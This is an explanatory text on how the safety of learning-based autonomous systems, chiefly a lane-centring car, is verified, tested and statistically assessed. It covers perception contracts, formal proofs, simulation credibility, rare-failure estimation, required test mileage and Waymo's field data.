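A perception contract is an assume-guarantee contract that limits how far perception outputs may be from the truth in each situation. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, the contract must allow every output that the real perception system could give, over at least part of the environment. The whole system must also remain safe for any output that the contract allows.

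A simplified version of the lane-centring car shows how to prove the second condition. Suppose that at each step the car corrects half of the sideways offset it perceives. If the true offset is x and the perception error is e, the new offset is

x − ½(x + e) = ½x − ½e

Suppose the contract limits the error to 80 centimetres in either direction. A car that starts a step no more than 95 centimetres from the centre then ends it at most 47.5 + 40 = 87.5 centimetres away. That is still within 95 centimetres, so the same argument applies to every later step, and the car never leaves its lane. The proof uses no probabilities and holds even if the error lasts forever.

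*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* explains that engineers check the first condition with test data, because the perception system and its dependence on the environment are too complex to analyse. Suppose a team tests the detector on 1,000 independent images and never sees an error above 80 centimetres. With 95 percent confidence, this shows only that fewer than about 0.3 percent of images break the contract. At 100 frames a second, that could still mean a bad frame about every three seconds. A single bad frame may do no harm, but the proof no longer applies once it occurs.

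Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and, in *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), for aircraft landing. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) is more explicit about its reliance on data. It combines a proof about a Markov model, which uses ranges of probabilities instead of single values, with a check of whether the model fits the place where the system will operate. The proof gives a minimum probability that the system is safe if the model fits, and the check gives a separate level of confidence that it does.

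### Generating the images

The most direct replacement for a camera is a second network that generates the images. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained such a network for a car with emergency braking. It takes the car's state and a few physical quantities, such as the lighting, and produces the image the camera would capture. The generator and the braking network together form one larger network with few inputs, so the methods that worked for ACAS Xu can be used again.

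The proof begins with a small range of initial states. A program calculates limits on all the images the camera could produce from those states under any permitted lighting, then on all the braking commands that could follow, and then on the car's next state. It repeats this for each step of the approach. The limits loosen with each step, so the program often has to split the range into smaller pieces, analyse several steps at once or work backwards from the collision.

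An earlier method left 38 percent of the starting states unresolved in a greyscale version of this problem. Akinwande and colleagues resolved all of them using the same image generator. With their own generator, they resolved more than 80 percent of the starting states in a colour version, for which nobody had reported results. A resolved state is one the program has either proved safe or marked as unsafe, so these percentages don't measure how safe the car is.

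Unlike the table of error rates, this method covers errors that persist, because the proof allows for the worst permitted lighting at every step. But it covers only the kinds of variation that the generator includes. Akinwande and colleagues trained their generator on simulated images, which it may not reproduce accurately and which may themselves differ from images of a real road. They acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the quality of the model.

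### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof to much more capable AI systems. The developer would provide a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then produce a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or a limit on the probability that it does not. Other people could check the proof without trusting the system or its developer.

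The world model is the hardest part. Bak and Tran's model of two aircraft has only eight variables and still assumes that one aircraft flies straight. A model of a city street would have to include what pedestrians might do, and one for a general-purpose assistant would have to include how people might use its answers. The specification is also harder to write, because "the assistant causes no harm" lacks the precision of "the aircraft stay 500 feet apart."

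Scale is also a problem. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out that verification methods work only on small networks or only for changes to a few inputs. They argue that existing methods cannot provide a provable guarantee for systems with learned components, and propose statistical guarantees instead. Their measure of reliability again depends on the operational profile.

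Supporters have reasonable replies to some of these objections. The proof can cover a simple monitor and fallback instead of the large network. The world model can allow for a range of behaviour, so it doesn't have to be exact. For example, it could allow the other aircraft to turn at any rate up to a limit, and the proof would then cover every such turn.

But if the model allows too many behaviours, it may be impossible to prove the system safe. As Bak and Tran note, no system can guarantee safety against a faster aircraft that is trying to cause a collision. The designer has to exclude such behaviour from the model and justify the exclusion with evidence about how aircraft really fly.

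The proposal remains far from its goal in 2026. Proofs in this field still concern narrow systems, such as a car that brakes for one obstacle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, sets more modest aims. It advises engineers to concentrate on parts of the system they can specify precisely, rather than try to prove that a large general-purpose model is correct.

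The agenda's main idea is to place a structured world model between perception and planning. This model is an explicit description of the scene, such as a list of objects with their positions, speeds and relations. A large model may help build it from camera images, but the planner receives only the structured description. Each entry includes its units, uncertainty, supporting evidence and the conditions in which it is valid, and perception can report "unknown". Engineers can then prove, for example, that the planner always slows down for an unknown object in its path.

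In Tempe, a proof could have shown that the planner always used the woman's earlier positions, but not that those positions were correct. The agenda lists this problem, the accuracy of the structured description, among those still unsolved.

### Cheaper proofs

AI systems now write very large proofs that a computer checks step by step, which could make formal verification much cheaper. The October 2026 agenda describes how to use this ability for safety-critical systems. A model proposes a program, a specification or a proof, and an independent checker accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model uses the result to try again. Engineers have to trust the checker and the specification, but not the model, because a wrong proof fails the check.

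One application is using a model to translate a tested controller into another programming language. The model doesn't have to be a reliable translator in general, as long as a checker can confirm that this particular translation behaves the same way as the original. The agenda also suggests having models propose runtime monitors, which a checker would compare with the safety property they are supposed to enforce.

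Proofs that took less computation would help with several of the problems above. They could extend the ACAS Xu analysis to the moments between its one-second checks, for instance, or settle cases where the existing programs ran out of time. A team could also repeat a proof under many assumptions to find which ones the result depends on. Bak and Tran, for example, could have tested how sharply the other aircraft must turn before the speed range they found safe becomes unsafe.

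A computer can't check whether the assumptions are true or whether the specification is the right one. Bak and Tran's proof took only 32 minutes, but even a one-second proof wouldn't show whether real aircraft fly straight. According to the agenda, a model can write a specification that is consistent but doesn't express what the engineers intended, and a checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong property. As proofs become easier to produce, a larger share of the work will therefore go into observing the environment and comparing it with the model.

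## How are tests of the whole system chosen, and when can simulation be trusted?

Unlike a proof, which applies to a model of the system, a test runs the system itself, or at least its software. The whole system needs testing because a learned model's strong benchmark results do not establish that the integrated system behaves correctly, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) therefore lists integrating the component and testing the integration as separate activities, after verification of the trained model.

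### From stored images to public roads

Teams usually test in stages, with each stage using more of the real system or its real surroundings than the one before. The table shows what each stage could reveal about the lane-centring car.

| Test | What it adds | A problem it can reveal for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Component test | Stored images | The detector misses faded lines |
| Software in simulation | The rest of the software, in a closed loop | Small errors steer the car to positions where the detector does worse |
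| Hardware in the loop | The car's own computer and connections | Commands arrive late when the computer is busy |
| Closed track | The complete car on a real surface | The camera shakes, or the tyres slip on wet paint |
| Supervised operation | Public roads, with a trained driver ready to take over | The car follows a tar strip that nobody had listed |
| Shadow mode | Many ordinary drivers' cars | The detector fails in weather that the test area never has |

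*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) explains that a simulator for the complete software has to generate the sensor data step by step. It can't replay a recorded drive because the system is a closed loop, in which the software's actions affect later sensor data.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the car's real computer to a simulator, which supplies the camera signals and receives the steering commands. This exposes timing problems. If the computer takes an extra 80 milliseconds to process an image, a car at 31 metres per second travels another 2.5 metres before it responds.

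A closed track adds real brakes, tyres and light, and the team can stage dangerous events with dummies. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports track tests of a Tesla Model 3 using robotic platforms low enough for a car to drive over. In five runs, a dummy vehicle turned left across the Tesla's path, and in five others, a child-sized dummy crossed away from any crosswalk. The Tesla passed all ten. This shows that outsiders can test a commercial car without access to its software, but it is weak evidence of safety. Even if the runs were independent and random, they would only rule out failure rates above 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

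Supervised driving on public roads exposes the software to events that nobody planned. When the driver intervenes, though, the team can't see what the car would have done and has to work it out afterwards. In shadow mode, the new software runs in cars that people are driving, and its commands are logged instead of sent to the steering. This is safe enough to do in thousands of cars at once. But the human's steering determines the next image the software receives, so shadow mode is not a closed-loop test and can't show where the software's errors would have led.

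### Coverage, search and estimation

When a team runs 1,000 simulations and the car leaves its lane in 20 of them, what the result means depends on how the team chose the runs. If it picked one run for each type of situation in its description, the result shows which of those situations the car can't handle. If a program searched for failures, the count mainly shows how well the search worked. The 2 percent rate estimates how often the car fails only if the team drew situations as often as they occur in real driving, or corrected for the difference.

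Liu and colleagues separate these aims by using two tests, which they applied to Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, on simulated urban roads. The first resembles a driving test and covers 14 skills, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in. For that skill, the team extracted 11,701 real cut-ins from a dataset and graded each possible case by how hard the car would have to brake. They excluded trivial and impossible cases and sampled the riskiest of the rest most densely. Autoware failed the skill if any run had a collision.

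Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It collided in 79 percent of runs in which a pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk, even though the test bypassed its perception software and gave it every object's true position. It also failed the unprotected left turn, colliding in 2.6 percent of runs. The test deliberately overrepresents risky cases, so neither figure is an estimate of the crash rate in real driving.

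The confidence that a pass justifies also depends on what is assumed about untested cases. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) attaches a confidence level to each pass, assuming that a car which passes one case will probably pass similar ones. Autoware passed the cut-in test with 36 cases. Without that assumption, 36 random cases and no failures would only show that the failure rate is below 8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The paper's second test found a counterexample to the assumption. Autoware sometimes got stuck in a roundabout after replanning its path, but only when another vehicle was in one particular position relative to it. The developers have since fixed this.

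### Searching for failures

Engineers call a search for failures falsification because one failure disproves the claim that the system always meets a requirement. Random search is slow when failures are rare, so the search needs a score that shows how close each run came to failing. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes how to compute this score from a requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The score, called robustness, is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it did not, and its size gives the margin.

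| Requirement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| A quantity stays below a limit at one moment | Limit minus quantity |
| A always holds | Lowest score for A at any time |
| A holds at some time | Highest score for A at any time |
| A and B | Lower of the two scores |
| A or B | Higher of the two scores |

The lane-centring car could be required to always stay less than 95 centimetres from the centre. If its largest offset in a run is 40 centimetres, the robustness is 55. A largest offset of 80 centimetres scores 15, and one of 105 scores −10, which is a failure. A simple search starts with random scenarios and makes small changes to those with the lowest scores, such as tightening a bend or lengthening a gap in the paint. It keeps the changes that lower the score further.

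The robustness score can misdirect the search when a requirement mixes quantities on different scales. In an example from Corso and colleagues, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. Aircraft 600 feet apart horizontally and 40 feet apart vertically have a robustness of 100. At 450 feet horizontally and 130 feet vertically, the robustness is 30, so the search ranks this case as more dangerous. But if we divide each margin by its limit, the scores become 0.2 and 0.3, and the order reverses.

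Searches also find failures that hardly matter. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the search program learned to create dense fog that disabled the car's perception, and the car stopped mid-drive. This failure matters little for the lane-centring car, whose ODD requires 500 metres of visibility, though it would matter for a car that has to work in fog. Generated crashes may also involve drivers who stay aggressive throughout and never take emergency action, according to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026). One remedy is to add each scenario's probability to the score, so that the search looks for the most likely failure. Another is to penalise scenarios in which other drivers break traffic laws.

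A search that finds no failures may still have missed some. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that common falsification methods usually cover only a limited part of the region where failures occur.

### Estimating a rare failure

To estimate a failure probability P directly, a team can draw n scenarios at their real frequencies and count the failures. The relative standard error, which is the typical size of the error as a share of P, is

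√((1 − P) ÷ (n × P))

If P is one in a million, estimating it with a relative standard error of 10 percent requires 100 million simulations. At one second each, they would take more than three years on one computer.

Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Let p(x) be the real probability of scenario x, and q(x) the probability with which the team simulates it. The estimate is

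P ≈ (1 ÷ n) × sum of p(x) ÷ q(x) over all the runs that failed

Suppose the car drives into low sun on a wet road on one trip in 10,000, and leaves its lane on 1 percent of those trips. If it never fails otherwise, P is one in a million. The team now sets half of its simulations in low sun on a wet road. These conditions are 5,000 times as common in the tests as in reality, so each failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. About 20,000 simulations, with 100 failures among them, give the 10 percent error that took 100 million simulations before.

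The correction relies on real-world probabilities taken from the operational profile. If low sun on a wet road is twice as common in reality as in the profile, the estimate is half what it should be, however many simulations the team runs.

Importance sampling is also unreliable when the team doesn't know all the dangerous conditions. Suppose tar strips cause one more failure per million trips, so that the true P is two in a million. The team doesn't suspect this, and its other 10,000 simulations are ordinary trips. There is about a 1 percent chance that a tar strip causes a failure in any of them. In the other 99 percent of cases, the team reports half the true figure, one in a million, give or take 10 percent. If a tar-strip failure does appear, it counts as two failures, and the estimate jumps to about 100 in a million. The method is right on average, but almost every team would get an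 answer that was too low and looked precise.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tested standard methods on a mathematical example with two separate failure regions. A simple version of one method found only one of the regions. Its estimates of the failure probability were about 50 percent too low, although its reported relative error was often below 5 percent. A second method's estimates were 30 to 40 percent too low.

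Their remedy is to estimate an upper limit on the probability of failure. A program marks out a region that contains every failure, and probably some safe scenarios, then estimates the probability of the whole region. In a simulation of one car following another, they calculate that this takes about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for ordinary sampling. The estimate is guaranteed to be an upper limit only if any scenario more extreme than a failure is also a failure. That is plausible for how hard the car in front brakes, but doubtful for a camera, since a sun slightly above the horizon may cause worse glare than one that has almost set.

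A more general precaution is to run several searches from different starting points before choosing q, so that q covers every type of failure found. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) combine search and estimation in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. They fit a statistical model that takes little compute to run to the results so far, and use it to predict where failures lie.

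### Traffic that challenges the car

A traffic scenario consists of hundreds of decisions by other drivers, so nobody can choose q by hand. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose it in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). The surrounding vehicles drive as people do in recorded traffic, except that at selected moments one of them may make a dangerous move, with a probability the network sets. The program stores how much more likely it made each move and uses the product of these ratios to weight any crash.

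Most moments in traffic are useless for training the network because no crash is possible. Feng and colleagues removed these moments from the training data, discarding 99.3 percent of the time steps in one experiment.

On a simulated two-lane highway, with 400 metres of driving per test, the car crashed in one test in 6 million in ordinary traffic and one in 310 in the adversarial traffic. After weighting, the two methods' crash-rate estimates agreed. Estimating the crash rate to within 30 percent took 190 million tests in ordinary traffic and about 91,000 in the adversarial traffic, some 2,100 times fewer. Feng and colleagues checked this against more than 200 million ordinary simulations, so the evidence for this simple setting is strong. For 25-kilometre trips, the reduction was smaller, at about 940 times.

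A real car also drove on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests, where ordinary traffic would have needed more than 20 million. Samples this small can't show whether the network overlooked a type of crash. This happened in one version of the training. When the network learned from the traffic it was generating, crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the finished environment underestimated the crash rate.

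Liu and colleagues' second test builds on this research. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated test facility, and its estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash in about 330 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash at about a thousandth of that rate. Because the test bypassed perception, the estimate leaves out every error a learned detector would make.

This version picks out dangerous moments by estimating how likely a human driver would be to crash, because the tester has no model of the automated system. An automated car may fail where a human would have no difficulty, and the method does not make those failures more common. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 ordinary laps would have only a 3 percent chance of appearing in 3,500 laps. This limitation hardly affects the result for Autoware, which crashed often, but the method could miss most of the remaining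 risk in a much safer car.

### How accurate does a simulator have to be?

How far a simulator can be trusted depends on its purpose. One used only to find failures can be fairly crude, because engineers can repeat each failure on a track and discard the false ones. One used to compare two versions of the software must rank them correctly. One used to estimate a crash rate must accurately reproduce the sensor data, the behaviour of other road users and the frequency of events. UN regulators now treat the credibility of simulation as a subject of its own, and UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers it.

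Many studies examine the gap between simulation and reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review, counts 109 studies of scenarios and road users and 105 of perception. Of the perception studies, 56 concern only cameras.

The most obvious check is to compare real and simulated images of the same scene. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) did this with a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. Fully simulated camera images scored 0.21, and images from a mixed-reality setup, which combines real and virtual elements, scored 0.93. Mixed reality also cut the lidar error by more than 60 percent. But it worked less well in crowded scenes. With two obstacles, the overlap between the real and reproduced objects fell by 61 percent, to 0.29.

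Comparing the software's decisions on real and simulated images is more informative than comparing the images themselves, because similar images are neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid test. A simulated sky can differ from the real one without affecting lane detection, while a slight change in the contrast of worn paint could determine whether the detector finds the line. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of learned simulators, likewise questions the assumption that a better video-quality score means a better simulator.

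*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compared a planner's output on original images with its output on images from a learned simulator. The plans' end points, four seconds ahead, differed by a median of 15 centimetres, and the decision to go or stop was the same for 99.0 percent of images. That is a close match for comparing planners, but the other 1 percent matters more for estimating rare failures. The planner makes a new plan every 0.53 seconds, so a different decision could come up about once every 53 seconds. The comparison also used recorded scenes, and the match may be worse once the car has left the recorded path.

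Simulations of other drivers are harder to check, because there is no single right reaction to the car's behaviour. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) therefore compares distributions from simulation with those from recordings. For 1,715 moving vehicles, it compares how close they came to a collision, how sharply they accelerated or braked, and their relative speeds.

Liu and colleagues compare the crash rate in their simulated human traffic, 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, with the real rate of 3.00 × 10⁻⁶. The simulation produces crashes by making drivers occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle, and the team adjusted the probabilities of these errors until the mix of crash types matched the statistics. Much of the agreement therefore comes from fitting. Independent evidence would have to come from figures the team did not use for the adjustment, such as crash rates in another city.

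### Replacing the images with errors

A team that wants to test the planner and controller can leave out images altogether. The simulator supplies the true positions of objects, and a perception error model changes them before they reach the planner. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) writes the model as

perceived world = true world + error

and considers three types of error: random jumps, measurement noise and a bounded constant bias. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) explains the appeal, which is that the team avoids building a precise model of each sensor. Piazzoni and colleagues' simulations of a car that loses sight of other road users worked this way.

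An error model must reproduce how long errors last as well as how often they occur. Suppose a detector running at ten frames a second misses a vehicle in 5 percent of frames, and each period of misses lasts ten frames on average. A simple model of this has two states, "detected" and "missed". In each frame, it moves from "detected" to "missed" with a probability of 0.53 percent, and stays in "missed" with a probability of 90 percent. In this model, misses lasting a second or more begin about once every 52 seconds. If each frame instead had an independent 5 percent chance of a miss, they would begin about once every 34,000 years, and the tests would almost never include these long misses, which are the errors most likely to cause a crash.

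The team also has to use real recordings to measure these probabilities separately for conditions such as rain, darkness and distance. An error that never occurred in the recordings will not occur in the simulation. Error models therefore help the team find out which errors the rest of the car can tolerate, but they can't reveal new ways for the detector to fail.

### Learned simulators

*WorldOcc* (2026) compares the main ways to build a closed-loop simulator. Game engines have road users that react to the car, but their images look synthetic. Reconstruction simulators realistically re-render a recorded scene from new viewpoints, but have no trainable model of how other road users behave. Generative simulators, often called world models, use a neural network to produce the next images from earlier ones and the car's movements. They are realistic and flexible but need a lot of computation.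 *ZYT-World* (2026), for example, uses two graphics processors to produce four frames a second for a car with seven cameras.

The best test of such a simulator is whether it gives the same results as real driving. A team can run several versions of its software both in the simulator and in real cars, and check whether the versions rank in the same order in both. With only three versions, the rankings would agree by chance one time in six, so the team needs more. Even if the rankings agree, the simulated failure rates may be wrong.

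Rare events are the main weakness of learned simulators, because the recordings they learn from contain few crashes. Xiaomi's team trained *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), a learned simulator for driving and robotics, with added videos of crashes, cars leaving the road and aggressive manoeuvres from conventional simulators, and of hazards from an existing video generator. The team reviewed the generated videos by hand. This probably makes simulated crashes look more plausible. But the model then learns about crashes partly from other simulators, so agreement with those simulators is not independent evidence that it is right. Testing whether it is right would require recordings of real crashes and near-crashes that were kept out of the training data.

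### Correcting simulation with real runs

A team can also measure a simulator's error and subtract it. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this for robots with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. The team runs many scenarios in simulation only, and a small random sample of scenarios both in simulation and in reality. The estimate is

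average of the simulated results + average of (real result − simulated result) in the paired runs

Suppose the lane-centring car comes too close to the line in 4 percent of 10,000 simulations. In 100 paired runs, it does so 7 times on the track and 5 times in simulation. Adding the difference of 2 percentage points as a correction raises the estimate to 6 percent.

The gain in precision depends on how often the two results in a pair agree. If they differ in 4 of the 100 pairs, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the real runs alone. Matching that precision without the simulator would take about 60 more track runs. If the simulator had the right overall failure rate but failed in different scenarios from the real car, it would not improve the estimate, and this simple form of the method could make the estimate less precise.

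*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) shows how to get a confidence interval that is valid for small samples by adding an interval for the correction to one for the simulated average. It assigns about 90 percent of the permitted chance of error to the correction, which is estimated from far fewer runs.

The real runs must be a random sample of the scenarios in question. If the team leaves out scenarios too dangerous to stage, the correction applies only to the rest. Rare failures are a bigger obstacle. If the car leaves its lane once in a million runs, 100 pairs will almost certainly contain no departures, and the correction will be zero. But 100 real runs without a departure are compatible with a rate of up to 3 percent, which is 30,000 times as high. The method is therefore better suited to quantities that every run produces, such as the smallest distance to the line. To estimate the probability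 of crossing the line from those distances, the team still has to make an assumption about how the most extreme runs behave.

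## How much testing is enough?

A hundred track runs without a departure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 percent because of a simple rule. If a system fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 ÷ n, and any larger p would probably have produced at least one failure. So after n runs without a failure,

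95 percent upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The rule also works for hours or miles. The target for the lane-centring car is fewer than one failure in 100 million hours, so the team needs 300 million hours without a failure. A thousand cars driving day and night would take 34 years to reach that total, and at 31 metres per second they would cover about 21 billion miles. If the cars fail once during the test, the team needs about 470 million hours in total.

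Many cars that meet the required failure rate would not pass this test. A car with half the permitted rate has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 million hours without a failure, and a car with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74 percent chance.

Herd and colleagues point out that the rule assumes a single, constant failure rate, which rarely fits learned components. The test hours therefore have to match the operational profile, or the team has to estimate the failure rate for each situation separately.

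### Matching human drivers, and beating them

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the rule to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. An automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

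Showing an improvement usually takes much more driving. The last row of the table gives the distance needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement if the cars really are 20 percent safer.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a failure to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
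| Miles to show that a rate 20% lower is an improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In 275 million miles, we would expect 3 deaths with human drivers and 2.4 with cars that are 20 percent safer, a difference too small to detect by counting. In 11 billion miles, we would expect 124 and 99. The second number typically varies by about 10 (the square root of 99) through chance, so a gap of 25 is large enough to detect. Detecting an improvement of only 5 percent would take 215 billion miles.

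The human rate also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014, with no sign of improvement. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot show that a vehicle's death rate is low by test-driving it before release.

### The same limit in ordinary software

Software engineers had faced this problem before. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If the system just met that target, engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

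One proposed shortcut was to extrapolate from the bugs already fixed. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over six stages of bug removal. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to these figures and estimated that the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the last, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running the program. The trend also might not hold for that many fixes.

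Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly describes the levels of reliability that engineers can justify scientifically as "relatively modest". For example, if every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50 percent chance of running for another 1,000 without one, but only a 1 percent chance of running for another 99,000.

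Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with the arithmetic, which rules out only the most demanding targets.

### Starting from earlier evidence

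The 3 ÷ n rule uses no evidence about a car except its mileage. Researchers at City, University of London, reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem to include earlier evidence. One of them explains in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that justify some confidence in it before it drives.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to combine that confidence with the mileage. The team commits to one statement, such as "we are 90 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than ε". Many detailed beliefs fit this statement, and the calculation uses the one least favourable to the car. It assumes that a good car has a failure rate of exactly ε, and that a bad car's rate is only just above the target p, where testing is least likely to expose it. If θ is the initial confidence, then after n miles without a failure,

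confidence that the rate is at most p = θe^(−εn) ÷ [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Suppose p is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and ε is a tenth of that.

| Initial confidence that the car is ten times as safe as human drivers | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

High starting confidence cuts the required distance to about a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, while low starting confidence nearly doubles it. To use the shorter distance, the team must justify its 90 percent starting confidence with simulations, proofs and component tests, which have assumptions of their own. If that evidence justified only 50 percent, the same 76 million miles would support a final confidence of 68 percent, not 95. The City researcher likewise says that confidence after safe driving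 depends heavily on confidence beforehand, and that strong claims remain hard to prove.

### Counting more frequent events

Counting events more common than deaths also reduces the test miles needed. In a mailing-list discussion of Kalra and Paddock's study, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes, since seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars. He estimated that a million miles would be enough. Thomas (2016) replied that this holds only if the cars encounter the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

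It also assumes that an automated car's crashes are as likely to be fatal as a human driver's. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for each death. Suppose an automated car crashes 80 percent less often, but each crash is five times as likely to be fatal. The death rate would be unchanged. This could happen if the car avoids nearly all minor collisions but doesn't brake at all for an object it fails to recognise, whereas a human driver would usually brake, even if late.

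### Testing around known examples

A test result for one image also tells us something about very similar images. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues use this in a reliability assessment model for classifiers. They divide the possible inputs into small regions, estimate what share of the inputs in each region the classifier gets wrong, and weight these shares by the operational profile. The sum estimates the probability of misclassifying a random input in real use.

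Each region has to be small enough that all inputs in it have the same correct label. The team can then test many altered versions of a labelled image without labelling each one. This gives a much better estimate for inputs close to known images, but it doesn't help with a tar strip that appears in none of those images. The team also needs to know how often inputs from each region occur, which is much harder for camera images than for weather. The result is an error rate per input, and converting it into hazards per hour again depends on how long errors persist.

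### Multiplying failure rates

Redundancy seems to offer the largest saving. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. Each version fails once in a million runs, a rate that is practical to test. If the failures are independent, the probability that two versions fail together is about

3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 3 × 10⁻¹²

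Suppose a system runs three versions of a component once per second and takes the majority output, and each version fails about once in a million runs, or once in 280 hours. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours, and nobody has to test for anywhere near that long to show it. But if the versions always fail on the same inputs, the system fails as often as a single version.

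Shared causes of failure, such as heavy rain that disables both a camera and a lidar, can invalidate the calculation even when they account for few failures. If three obstacle detectors each fail once in 10,000 hours, and 1 percent of those failures come from a cause that affects all three, such as spray from a truck, that cause alone makes the whole system fail once in a million hours. This is a hundred times the rate allowed for the lane-centring car, and adding a fourth detector with the same weakness would not help. To meet the target, the team would have to show that shared causes account for less than 0.01 percent of failures, and measuring that directly takes as much testing as measuring the system's failure rate.

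Butler and Finelli show that a team could easily miss correlated failures between versions. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and failures are independent, any given pair would fail together once in 10 billion hours. If the pair actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably still show no joint failures.

There is good evidence that separate versions of a program fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99 percent confidence. Networks trained on similar data have a further reason to share weaknesses, since the same situations are missing from their training. Redundancy can still make a car much safer,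 but multiplying the failure rates does not show how much safer.

### What driverless fleets show in 2026

The largest body of field evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages, and the ranges don't include uncertainty in the human crash rate.

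| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

These reductions are far too large to be chance, but they do not show whether the death rate is lower, since Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. At the US average rate, we would expect three or four deaths in this distance, so even zero deaths would be barely enough to show that the cars match human drivers. At 25 mph, 271.3 million miles is only 11 million hours, less than 4 percent of what the lane-centring car's target would require. The fleet drove these miles after release, so they do not contradict Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about testing before release.

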